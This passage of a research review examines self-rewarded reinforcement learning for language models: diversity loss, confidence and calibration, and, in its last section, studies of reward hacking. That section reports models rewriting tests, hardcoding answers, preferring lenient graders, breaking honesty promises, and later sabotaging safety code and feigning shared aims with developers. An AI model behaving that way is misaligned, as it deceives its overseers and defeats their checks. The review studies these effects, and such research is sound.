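Agreement among samples for one question is easier to track across domains because pass@1 and pass@k are enough to detect it. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 base models with TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a standard form of majority-vote training, using three sets of mathematics problems. They tested each resulting model on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA's graduate-level science questions. The scores are percentages.

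| Training problems | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.4 | 85.6 | 34.9 | 88.0 |
| MATH training set | 36.5 | 81.4 | 38.1 | 77.1 |
| MATH500 | 36.2 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 84.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 35.1 | 73.5 | 38.3 | 74.7 |

In all six runs, pass@1 rose and pass@16 fell by 4 to 13 points. After training only on mathematics, the models answered science questions correctly slightly more often on a single attempt, but they found the correct answer to fewer questions within 16 attempts.

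The narrower gap between pass@1 and pass@16 on GPQA is a sign of lost variety, but it should not be read as a loss of scientific knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would give a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of $1 - 0.75^{16}$, or 99%. Even the untrained models had a pass@16 below 99%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* warns that pass@k may be less reliable on multiple-choice tests, and it is clearly less reliable there as a measure of ability.

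The scores also rule out the more extreme kind of uniformity, in which a model chooses the same letter for every question. Such a model would score near 25% on both pass@1 and pass@16, assuming the correct letters are evenly spread, and the trained models' scores were far from that.

When models are trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the effect is weaker on problems less similar to those. The table gives the gap between pass@16 and pass@1, in percentage points, before and after training.

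| Test | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (the training problems) | 22.4 | 0.0 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 22.6 | 14.0 |
| AMC | 35.9 | 22.2 | 38.9 | 19.6 |
| MATH500 | 22.2 | 10.7 | 27.9 | 9.4 |
| GPQA | 51.2 | 38.4 | 53.1 | 36.4 |

On the training problems, the gap vanished. The 4B model solved five of the 30 problems every time and never solved the other 25. Roughly a third to two thirds of the gap remained on other mathematics problems, and about 70% to 75% remained on science questions. Part of the narrowing on MATH500 comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for extra attempts to help. On GPQA, the 4B model's accuracy hardly changed, so almost all of the narrowing comes from the fall in pass@16.

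The effect was much less visible on broader tests with fewer attempts. After training on MATH, the 8B model's pass@4 fell from 74.5% to 73.9% on MMLU-Pro and from 54.1% to 53.3% on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. On BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it changed by no more than 0.1 points. Pass@1 rose on all three tests, by 6.1 points on MMLU-Pro, so the extra attempts added less than before.

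### Keeping variety during training

Zhou and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss. Their method, EVOL-RL, still rewards agreement with the majority, but it gives extra credit for unusual reasoning. A program converts each response's reasoning into a vector and compares it with the other samples for the same problem. The novelty score of response $i$ is

$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{s}_i + m_i)$$

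where $\bar{s}_i$ is its average similarity to the responses on the same side of the vote and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest of all the other responses. Depending on this score, a majority response gets a reward between 0.5 and 1 and a minority response gets one between −1 and −0.5. A novel minority response can therefore never beat a majority one. The method also adds a bonus for token entropy and changes the clipping rule so that rare but highly rewarded responses can gain probability faster.

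On GPQA, pass@16 ranged from 87.8% to 92.2% across the six settings and was at or above its starting level in all of them. Pass@1 was higher than with TTRL in every setting. All of this training was on mathematics, so methods that preserved variety there also preserved it on science questions.

It is less clear which part of the method is responsible for the benefit. When Zhou and colleagues trained the 4B model on MATH500 without the new clipping rule, its pass@16 on GPQA dropped from 89.1% to 81.8%. When they removed both the clipping rule and the entropy bonus, it was 88.8%. Either the parts interact oddly, or results vary by several points from run to run. Removing the novelty score lowered pass@16 by nearly eight points after training on MATH500 but by less than one after training on AIME 2024.

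The preserved variety is also useful during training. With TTRL on MATH500, among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct sample fell from 45.1% at step 40 to 38.3% at step 105. With EVOL-RL, it rose from 45.3% to 55.5%. A wrong answer can be outvoted later only if some samples still contain a different one, so the loss of alternatives makes existing errors harder to correct.

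### Loss of variety under verified rewards

Verified rewards can have this effect too. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that training on them reduces the variety of answers to questions the model has solved, and that the loss spreads to questions it hasn't solved. Under GRPO, a question with only wrong samples contributes nothing to the reward-driven update, so any loss of variety on it must come from updates on other questions.

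Training that concentrates probability on fewer answers in one domain can do the same in others, even when the reward is based on correct answers. The loss of variety on GPQA's science questions therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to seek agreement.

Zhou and colleagues used verified rewards to train Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH, with and without their three additions. On GPQA, a set of science questions outside the training domain, the additions raised pass@16 by 7.1 points, while pass@1 stayed about the same or improved. Ordinary training on verified rewards therefore produced less variety on these questions than training with the additions. But the comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that either had less variety than the base model.

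Verified rewards sometimes raise pass@16 on a held-out domain. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, training on eight mathematics problems with known answers raised the pass@16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GPQA by 31.5 points. Random guessing would score 99% on this measure, so a model with that much room to improve had probably been failing to give usable answers. An improvement in format can therefore hide a loss of variety, and a fair comparison of verified and self-generated rewards requires models that already answer in the required format.

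### Variety in reasoning and open-ended writing

All these tests use questions with short answers, which a program can extract and compare. They can't show whether a self-rewarded model's stories or conversations would become more alike. Measuring that requires comparing whole responses.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* does this for mathematical reasoning in models trained on verified rewards. A judge model sorts 16 responses to a problem into $K$ groups that use the same strategy. If a share $p_i$ of the responses falls in group $i$, the diversity score is

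$$\text{Div} = \frac{N_{\text{eff}} - 1}{K - 1}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i\Bigr)$$

and zero if there is only one group. By this measure, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept more variety on its eight training problems than the Qwen models did, although it improved less on new problems. On MATH500, its score was much lower than on the training problems, so variety in one place is a poor guide to variety in another even within mathematics.

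A weakness of the score is that it measures how evenly a model uses its strategies more than how many it has. If the responses split evenly between two strategies, the score is 1. If 13 responses use one strategy and the other three each use a different one, the score is only 0.33, even though there are four strategies. The effective number of strategies, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is almost the same in both cases (2.00 and 1.99), so the difference comes from dividing by $K - 1$.

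For open-ended writing, a better choice would be $N_{\text{eff}}$ alone or the average similarity between responses, which Zhou and colleagues use in their novelty score. Researchers would need to apply either measure both to repeated responses to one request and to responses to different requests, because a model could write a different story each time and still give them all the same ending.

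## Measures of confidence and calibration

A model's confidence can mean the probabilities it gives to its tokens, the agreement among its samples, or a percentage it states in words. Training on certainty rewards raises token confidence, but the model is overconfident only if its confidence exceeds its accuracy. No known study has compared the two on a held-out domain after self-rewarded training. The available evidence comes from the training domain and from one experiment with outside labels, which shows that good calibration can transfer to other domains.

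### Three measures of confidence

Token confidence and agreement between samples can differ widely in the same model. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens and is certain of all but one, an early token where it chooses between two methods with equal probability. One method gives the answer 10 and the other gives 12. The average log probability per token is $\log(0.5)/500$, or about −0.0014, which looks like near-certainty, but the samples split evenly between the two answers. Conversely, samples from the collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues agreed completely, although most of their tokens were almost random.

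Calibration error can improve without any change in how a model judges its own answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Qwen3-14B to state its confidence accurately on trivia questions. The reward combined correctness with a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Over 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy on the training questions varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Calibration error fell from 0.194 to 0.121 and later rose to 0.222, almost entirely because accuracy changed. The runs were only lightly tuned.

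*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a likely reason why the stated confidence values barely moved. Reinforcement learning gives feedback only on what the model samples, so a model that nearly always states about 90% confidence rarely gets feedback showing that 60% would have received a higher reward.

### Confidence that rises with accuracy

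If a model is right 80% of the time but only 65% confident, raising its confidence to 80% improves its calibration. A rise in confidence is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence unless the model's accuracy is also known.

Most token-level measures of confidence can't be compared with accuracy. In Jin and colleagues' code experiments, the average log probability per token rose from about −1.05 to between −0.21 and −0.10. A 1,000-token program with an average of −0.10 has a probability of $e^{-100}$ but could still be correct, because this is the probability of writing that exact text.

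Average confidence also depends on which tokens are included. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that confidence correlated best with accuracy in the last few tokens of a response and hardly at all in the early ones. An average over the whole response mixes these last tokens with the less informative early ones.

In one study that trained models with a token-entropy reward, accuracy and confidence rose together during training, both for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 83 AMC problems and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500. The study presents this as support for using confidence as a reward. But the models were tested on the same problems they trained on, so the result doesn't show that the pattern holds for new mathematics problems, let alone other domains. Accuracy and confidence can also rise together while calibration gets worse. If accuracy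 rises from 50% to 60% and confidence from 70% to 99%, the gap between them grows from 20 points to 39.

Only the GSM8K experiment used separate training and test problems, and both sets contain the same kind of word problem. Five of the six models gained at most 1.1 points, and three of those five scored slightly below models trained only on a reward for correct formatting. The sixth, Mistral-7B-Instruct, rose from 38.1% to 49.2%, compared with 39.3% when trained on the formatting reward.

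### Certainty on correct and incorrect programs

To compare certainty on correct and incorrect programs at step 105, Jin and colleagues drew eight responses to each LiveCodeBench v5 problem from the model trained on self-certainty and from the control model trained on verified rewards. They scored the responses with all four of their certainty measures and summarized the separation with the rank-biserial correlation

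$$r = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{incorrect}}) - P(s_{\text{correct}} < s_{\text{incorrect}})$$

where the two scores belong to a randomly chosen correct program and a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 1 if every correct program outscores every incorrect one, and 0 if neither kind tends to score higher.

On all four measures, the correlation was weaker after self-certainty training than after verified training. Models trained on the other three certainty rewards showed the same pattern. Jin and colleagues conclude that certainty became less informative because it rose uniformly.

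However, a uniform increase in the scores would leave $r$ unchanged, because $r$ depends only on their order. Suppose that three incorrect programs score 20, 22 and 24, and three correct ones score 23, 25 and 27. Correct programs win eight of the nine pairings, so $r$ is 0.78. Adding 10 to every score leaves $r$ at 0.78. If the correct programs gain 10 and the incorrect ones gain 12, $r$ falls to 0.33. A weaker correlation therefore means that the order changed, for instance because certainty rose more for incorrect programs than for correct ones.

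The comparison is with the control model, not the model before training, so verified training may have widened the separation while certainty training left it unchanged. The correlation also pools all the problems. A model may be more certain on easy problems, where more of its programs are correct, so $r$ may partly reflect differences in difficulty. The training reward compares only responses to the same problem, and a pooled correlation can't show how well certainty separates correct from incorrect responses within a problem.

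LiveCodeBench belongs to the training domain, but researchers could repeat the analysis on mathematics by scoring the certainty of the models' AIME responses.

### Better calibration from a confidence-based reward

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic et al., 2025) reports that a reward based on the model's own confidence can improve calibration. A frozen copy of the model writes ten responses to each question, each starting with a different one of the ten most probable first tokens. A program finds the answer in each response and computes its probability disparity, which is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer only. The responses, ranked by this disparity, are used to train a reward model, which then scores the original model's responses as it trains with PPO, an older algorithm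 related to GRPO.

The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) before and after this training, in percent.

| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | ARC Easy | 97.0 | 97.0 | 16.1 | 5.1 |
| Phi-2 | CommonsenseQA | 54.5 | 61.1 | 25.1 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | MultiArith | 79.4 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
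| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 53.7 | 58.6 | 42.9 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MultiArith | 98.1 | 98.8 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 85.6 | 88.1 | 12.2 | 12.5 |

ARC Easy and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests of elementary science and common sense, and the other two contain arithmetic word problems. Calibration improved clearly on multiple choice but changed little on arithmetic.

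The largest improvement did not come from curing overconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the part of the calibration error that comes from overconfidence can't exceed the error rate:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\max(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b,\,0) \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

Before training, Gemma 2 was wrong on only 3% of ARC Easy questions and had a calibration error of 16 points. If both figures come from the same answers, at least 13 of those points came from underconfidence. Training probably helped by making the model more confident, as a certainty reward would be expected to do. On CommonsenseQA, Phi-2's accuracy rose by 6.7 points and its calibration error fell by 5.5 points. If Phi-2 was overconfident, the gain in accuracy could account for the whole fall in calibration error.

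The method differs from ordinary certainty rewards in ways that might protect calibration. The frozen model supplies the confidence scores, so the model in training can't raise its reward just by becoming more certain of the same response. The scores also cover only the answer, so repetition elsewhere in a response doesn't raise them. But the scores alone don't guarantee good calibration. When van Niekerk and colleagues used the same kind of ranking with direct preference optimization, which trains on ranked pairs without a reward model, calibration error rose to 18.8% on ARC Easy and 30.9% on CommonsenseQA.

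A judge model compared responses to XSTest, a set of safety prompts, from models before and after training on arithmetic or CommonsenseQA. It preferred the trained models' responses 50.7% and 51.8% of the time, respectively, so there was little visible change. This comparison measures the quality of the responses, not their calibration.

### Overconfidence under outside rewards

Rewards from outside the model can also weaken the link between confidence and correctness. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on verified rewards raised the average log probability of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. Four versions of the run differed only in a term that encouraged or discouraged entropy. The more entropy a version lost, the more confident it became and the more the gap narrowed. Loss of entropy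 therefore seems to contribute to the problem whatever the source of the reward, though rewarding certainty encourages that loss directly.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural result of training on verified rewards, because the best policy puts all its probability on one correct response. But a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same expected reward, so the claim is too strong without an explanation of why training leads to the concentrated policy.

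*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) attributes overconfidence to the division by the standard deviation in GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict how likely it is that disabling a gene has a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the log probability that the prediction assigned to the observed result. Calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO but 0.04 when they removed the division, and accuracy was almost the same. PPO also had a calibration error of 0.04.

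Their explanation starts from the true advantage of stating a probability $\hat p$ for an outcome that occurs with probability $p$:

$$A = p\,\bigl(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\bigr) + (1-p)\,\bigl(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\bigr)$$

Here $r(\hat p,1)$ and $r(\hat p,0)$ are the rewards if the outcome does or doesn't occur, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average rewards in those two cases. GRPO divides each term by the spread of the rewards in that case. Under a log reward, the rewards for confident predictions vary much more when the predictions are wrong, so the division shrinks the penalty for being wrong more than the gain for being right.

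Two samples are enough to show the effect. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the model states 0.7 in one sample and 0.9 in the other. If the outcome occurs, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.11, so the higher prediction scores 0.13 above their mean. If it doesn't occur, the rewards are −1.20 and −2.30, so the higher prediction scores 0.55 below the mean. Its average advantage is $0.8(0.13) - 0.2(0.55)$, or about −0.01, so the two predictions are almost equally good. After division by the standard deviation, the higher prediction's advantage is +1 if the outcome occurs and −1 if it doesn't, for an average of $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$. The higher of any two different predictions would get the same +0.6, so training pushes the model toward the highest probability it can state. In a simulation, Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO pushed predictions toward the highest probability for outcomes with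 probabilities above 0.5 and toward the lowest for those below.

*EmoCaliber* (2025) reports a similar problem in a model that names the emotion in an image and states its confidence. With GRPO and a Brier reward, most of the stated confidence values rose above 0.9. Calibration improved after the division was removed and a log reward replaced the Brier reward, but both changes were made together, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one alone.

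Many self-rewarded runs use GRPO, so the resulting overconfidence may come partly from the algorithm. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, certainty separated correct from incorrect programs less well in the self-certainty model than in the control. GRPO's normalization alone can't explain that difference, because both runs used GRPO.

### Calibration that transfers

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state how likely its answers to trivia questions were to be wrong, then tested it on the grade-school mathematics of GSM8K. They sampled several answers to each question from the original model and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to examples labeled right or wrong, converted this measure into a target probability of error $u_{\text{cal}}$. In the last stage,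 the model received a question with an answer already written, reasoned about it and stated its uncertainty $u$. The reward was

$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\,|u-u_{\text{cal}}|)$$

so any value within 0.05 of the target earned the maximum.

The table compares this reward with a Brier reward and with asking the original model to reason about its uncertainty. AUROC is the chance that the model states less uncertainty about a correct answer than about an incorrect one, so 50% is no better than random ranking. All figures are percentages.

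| Method | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.99 | 51.89 | 32.22 | 53.79 |
| Original model, asked to reason | 34.17 | 66.18 | 22.25 | 62.17 |
| Brier reward | 15.70 | 83.36 | 33.28 | 66.89 |
| Entropy-based target | 7.20 | 81.53 | 3.15 | 66.73 |

Calibration learned on trivia transferred to mathematics with the entropy-based target but not with the Brier reward. The two rewards gave almost the same AUROC on mathematics, so the ability to rank answers by confidence can transfer even when the overall level of confidence is wrong. Normalization may have biased the Brier reward in the way Bereket and Leskovec describe, because that reward depends on whether a single answer was right, whereas the entropy-based target is fixed for each question.

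A low calibration error on one held-out test could also be partly luck. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The trained model did only moderately better than that, with an AUROC of 67%. Jenane and colleagues tested one model and one held-out domain.

A well-calibrated model can still behave badly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that some rewards for calibration can favor deliberately wrong answers. Under the Brier score alone, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average if it honestly states 60%. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0%, it is perfectly calibrated and earns 0, the highest possible score. Adding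 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive, because the honest attempt then earns 0.36 on average. Jenane and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the answers in advance.

Their targets depend on correctness labels, so the reward is not self-generated. Their experiment shows that a learned way of stating confidence can carry over to another domain, but it doesn't show whether overconfidence learned from a self-generated reward would carry over too.

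### The missing test

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding low entropy may eventually make models overconfident, and recommends checking calibration even when it isn't part of the reward. The closest results either come from the training problems or don't measure calibration.

*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows four AIME 2024 problems on which a model's samples converged on a wrong answer while its average confidence rose toward 1. This is overconfidence in the strict sense, but the model was adapting to those same problems, so the examples don't show transfer. They also come from a version of the method without its target cache. Another experiment in the paper takes models calibrated on mathematics and continues training them on factual questions, so it doesn't test what carries over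 without further training.

After Zhou and colleagues trained a 4B model on AIME 2024, its responses to GPQA's science questions became less varied, while its accuracy hardly changed. If its samples also agreed more on wrong answers, then its confidence, as measured by agreement among samples, rose without a matching rise in accuracy. But the model may have been underconfident by this measure before training, in which case more agreement would have improved its calibration.

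The collapsed 3B model of Joarder and colleagues would suit a direct test, because it could still answer some MMLU-Pro questions. On the questions where it chose an option, researchers could compare its accuracy with the probability it gave to that option, then do the same for the model before training and for one trained with verified rewards. Until someone does this, the transfer of overconfidence in the strict sense remains untested.

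## Comparison cases: exploiting a reward set by others

When a person or a program outside the model sets the reward, the model can sometimes raise its score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might rewrite the tests that check its code. Several studies have trained models to hack rewards on some tasks and then tested them on others. A few found much stronger signs of a disposition to pursue reward than any study of self-generated rewards has.

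### New exploits on new tasks

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models an arithmetic game in which they combine numbers to reach a target. The model writes its expression in one program file, and a second file contains the test. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes, so the model can earn it by solving the problem, by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number that is easy to reach.

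Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which involved cheating, and then trained them on the game with GRPO. They then tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The models could see up to three of the tests for each problem, but not the rest. A judge model counted a solution as a hack if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values that would pass them.

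Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the arithmetic game, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacks had involved rewriting the test file. On HumanEval, the models instead wrote the expected answers into their programs. This behavior was new and suited the new task, and Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models generalized a disposition to exploit rewards rather than a particular technique.

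The measure may overstate the increase in hacking because it counts only solutions that pass the visible tests. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions pass without hacking and three pass by hacking, so hacks make up 3.6% of the passes. If only five passed without hacking and three still passed by hacking, the share would be 37.5%. Passes without hacking would have to drop that far to explain the whole rise, so some increase in hacking is likely. A second experiment also links the HumanEval result to what the game rewarded. When Khalifa and colleagues penalized hacking during training on the game, the share of hacks on HumanEval fell from 38% to as low as 15%.

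A model may fail to hack on a new task because it can't find the exploit or because it doesn't tend to look for one. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI measured these separately. It fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit in coding problems and tested them on 13 other types, with and without a prompt asking for exploits. When asked, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the exploits, which suggests they had learned similar skills. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

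Hacking also spreads less to tasks that look unlike the training tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning in coding environments with exploitable rewards. They then tested it on coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a hack or a special case can pass. The hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these problems, but only slightly on another set and on single-turn writing tasks. The model often hacked the writing tasks before training, which left less room for an increase.

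### Choices that matter only for the score

The writing tasks come from *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which the prompt explains how a program or judge will grade the answer, and the answer exploits that method in a harmless way. Khursheed and colleagues describe an example in which the grader counts phrases such as "grateful" in a thank-you note, so a note can score highly by repeating them.

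Taylor and colleagues then tested the models on choices that weren't in the training conversations. The models tended to pick a lenient grader over a strict one, and they wrote generous reward functions when they had to write their own. The choice of grader affects only the score, so it is better evidence that a model aims at reward than a badly written program, which could also come from carelessness or lost ability.

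But this was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples and receives no reward. It may have learned to play an assistant who games evaluations, and such an assistant would also choose the lenient grader. The result is therefore evidence of a disposition to game evaluations, but it does not show that pursuing reward produced that disposition.

Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, used a method closer to reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tasks in which a flawed score favored behavior such as agreeing with the user's opinion. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring of its own answers.

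They tested the model on four other tasks. In one, it had to choose between a good program that failed an incorrect test and a bad one that passed every test by handling each case separately. In another, it could take an unethical action for a reward. The rate of hacking across the four tasks rose to 2.6 times its starting level. The increase ranged from one percentage point, on a task where the model could hide a complaint about its own conduct, to 19 points, on the choice between programs.

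The choice between programs is ambiguous evidence. According to the prompt, the tests would decide the model's evaluation, so the model could have chosen the program that passes just to follow instructions. But its written reasoning also mentioned evaluation more often after training, which suggests that training had reinforced a way of thinking about the grader that the model could use on other tasks.

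In separate experiments in the same study, the researchers gave models examples of hacking, examples of honest answers, or no examples. Hacking examples raised the hack rate on held-out tasks to between 1.3 and 2 times that of the better control. In most settings, honest examples also raised the rate above that of the untreated model. Comparing only with the untreated model would therefore have overstated the effect of the hacking examples, because part of the increase came from training on this kind of question.

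### Beliefs about the grader

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set claims that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other claims that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership prefers finishing the task.

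The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broken promises, grader rewards completion | Broken promises, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
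| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late checkpoint had followed the leadership, the difference would have had the opposite sign. The model was therefore sensitive to what it believed about the grader, and this sensitivity grew during training.

Højmark and colleagues ran a control that makes it unlikely that the late checkpoint had merely become more suggestible. They repeated the procedure with preferences about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences when the documents put them in conflict with those of users or developers. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and developers.

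Training on exploits had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b. The average shift toward the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 points for a version that had learned to hack. This is the clearest of the cases because Højmark and colleagues change only the model's beliefs and check whether its behavior follows them. They still treat the tendency as specific to certain kinds of input, since a model could reason about graders on programming tasks and ignore them in conversation.

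### Misbehavior on unrelated tasks

Reward hacking may also lead to misbehavior that earns no reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues told Claude models about certain exploits, either in the prompt or through invented documents. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its production models. Once the models had learned to hack, they also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code for safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

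MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this spread by changing the training instructions. When the prompt said that hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack but became much less misaligned elsewhere. The reward was the same under both instructions, so reward alone can't explain the difference. A more natural explanation is that hacking against instructions taught the models to be assistants that break rules. This would be a broad disposition, and the effect of the instructions is good evidence for it, but it differs from a disposition to seek reward.

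In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They used programming problems with three built-in exploits, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. When the models knew of the exploits only from invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

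Misalignment was much less consistent than hacking. In one of the most misaligned runs, Olmo 7B had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% over six tests, but most of that came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. The other five averaged 2.4%. The same training with the exploits disabled also made this model slightly more misaligned, so it is less certain that hacking caused the increase. For Olmo 32B, the increase over that control was statistically significant.

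Some of the misalignment appeared before any reinforcement learning. Training on the invented documents alone raised the scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. The effect of the prompt was also less clear. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions, and Olmo 7B learned to hack under every one, fastest when the prompt asked for it. On two tests, they report the most misalignment with "inoculation prompts", a term that usually means prompts that permit hacking. If they use it in that sense, this result is the opposite of Anthropic's.

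A change in instructions can also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, with prompts that presented it as acceptable. The models then passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a test prompt resembled the training prompts. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehavior if its form was similar. So when an instruction changes a model's behavior, researchers need to check whether the model is responding to the instruction's meaning or only to its form.

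A model can misbehave much more often when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A held-out test can therefore miss a learned behavior if it lacks the cues that trigger that behavior.

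### An agent that ignores the reward

An agent can competently pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still crossed the level skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

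To find out what the agent had learned to do, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far, whereas an agent that had learned to reach the wall should have stopped there. It had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the reward.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has lost its ability. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states and actions in an episode. They compare two probabilities,

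$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first averages over agents that pursue different reward functions $R$, and the second over fixed rules of behavior $d$ without a goal. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each $R$ and $d$ was beforehand. If $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger and the agent earns little reward, the agent is acting as if it had a goal other than the intended one.

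In a small maze, the behavior of an agent that went to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the goal-directed formula and 30 under the fixed-rule formula, so pursuit of a goal explained it far better. For an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck from a new starting point, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favors a fixed rule. The calculation is impractical for a language model, but the distinction also applies to collapsed models. Running past the coin takes skill, while a model that writes an empty template and then stops shows little sign of pursuing any goal.

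Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at collecting it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. The goal an agent learns can therefore depend on which alternative goals the training data rule out.

### Differences from self-generated rewards

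These cases are weak evidence about what self-rewarded models learn, because the training differs in several ways.

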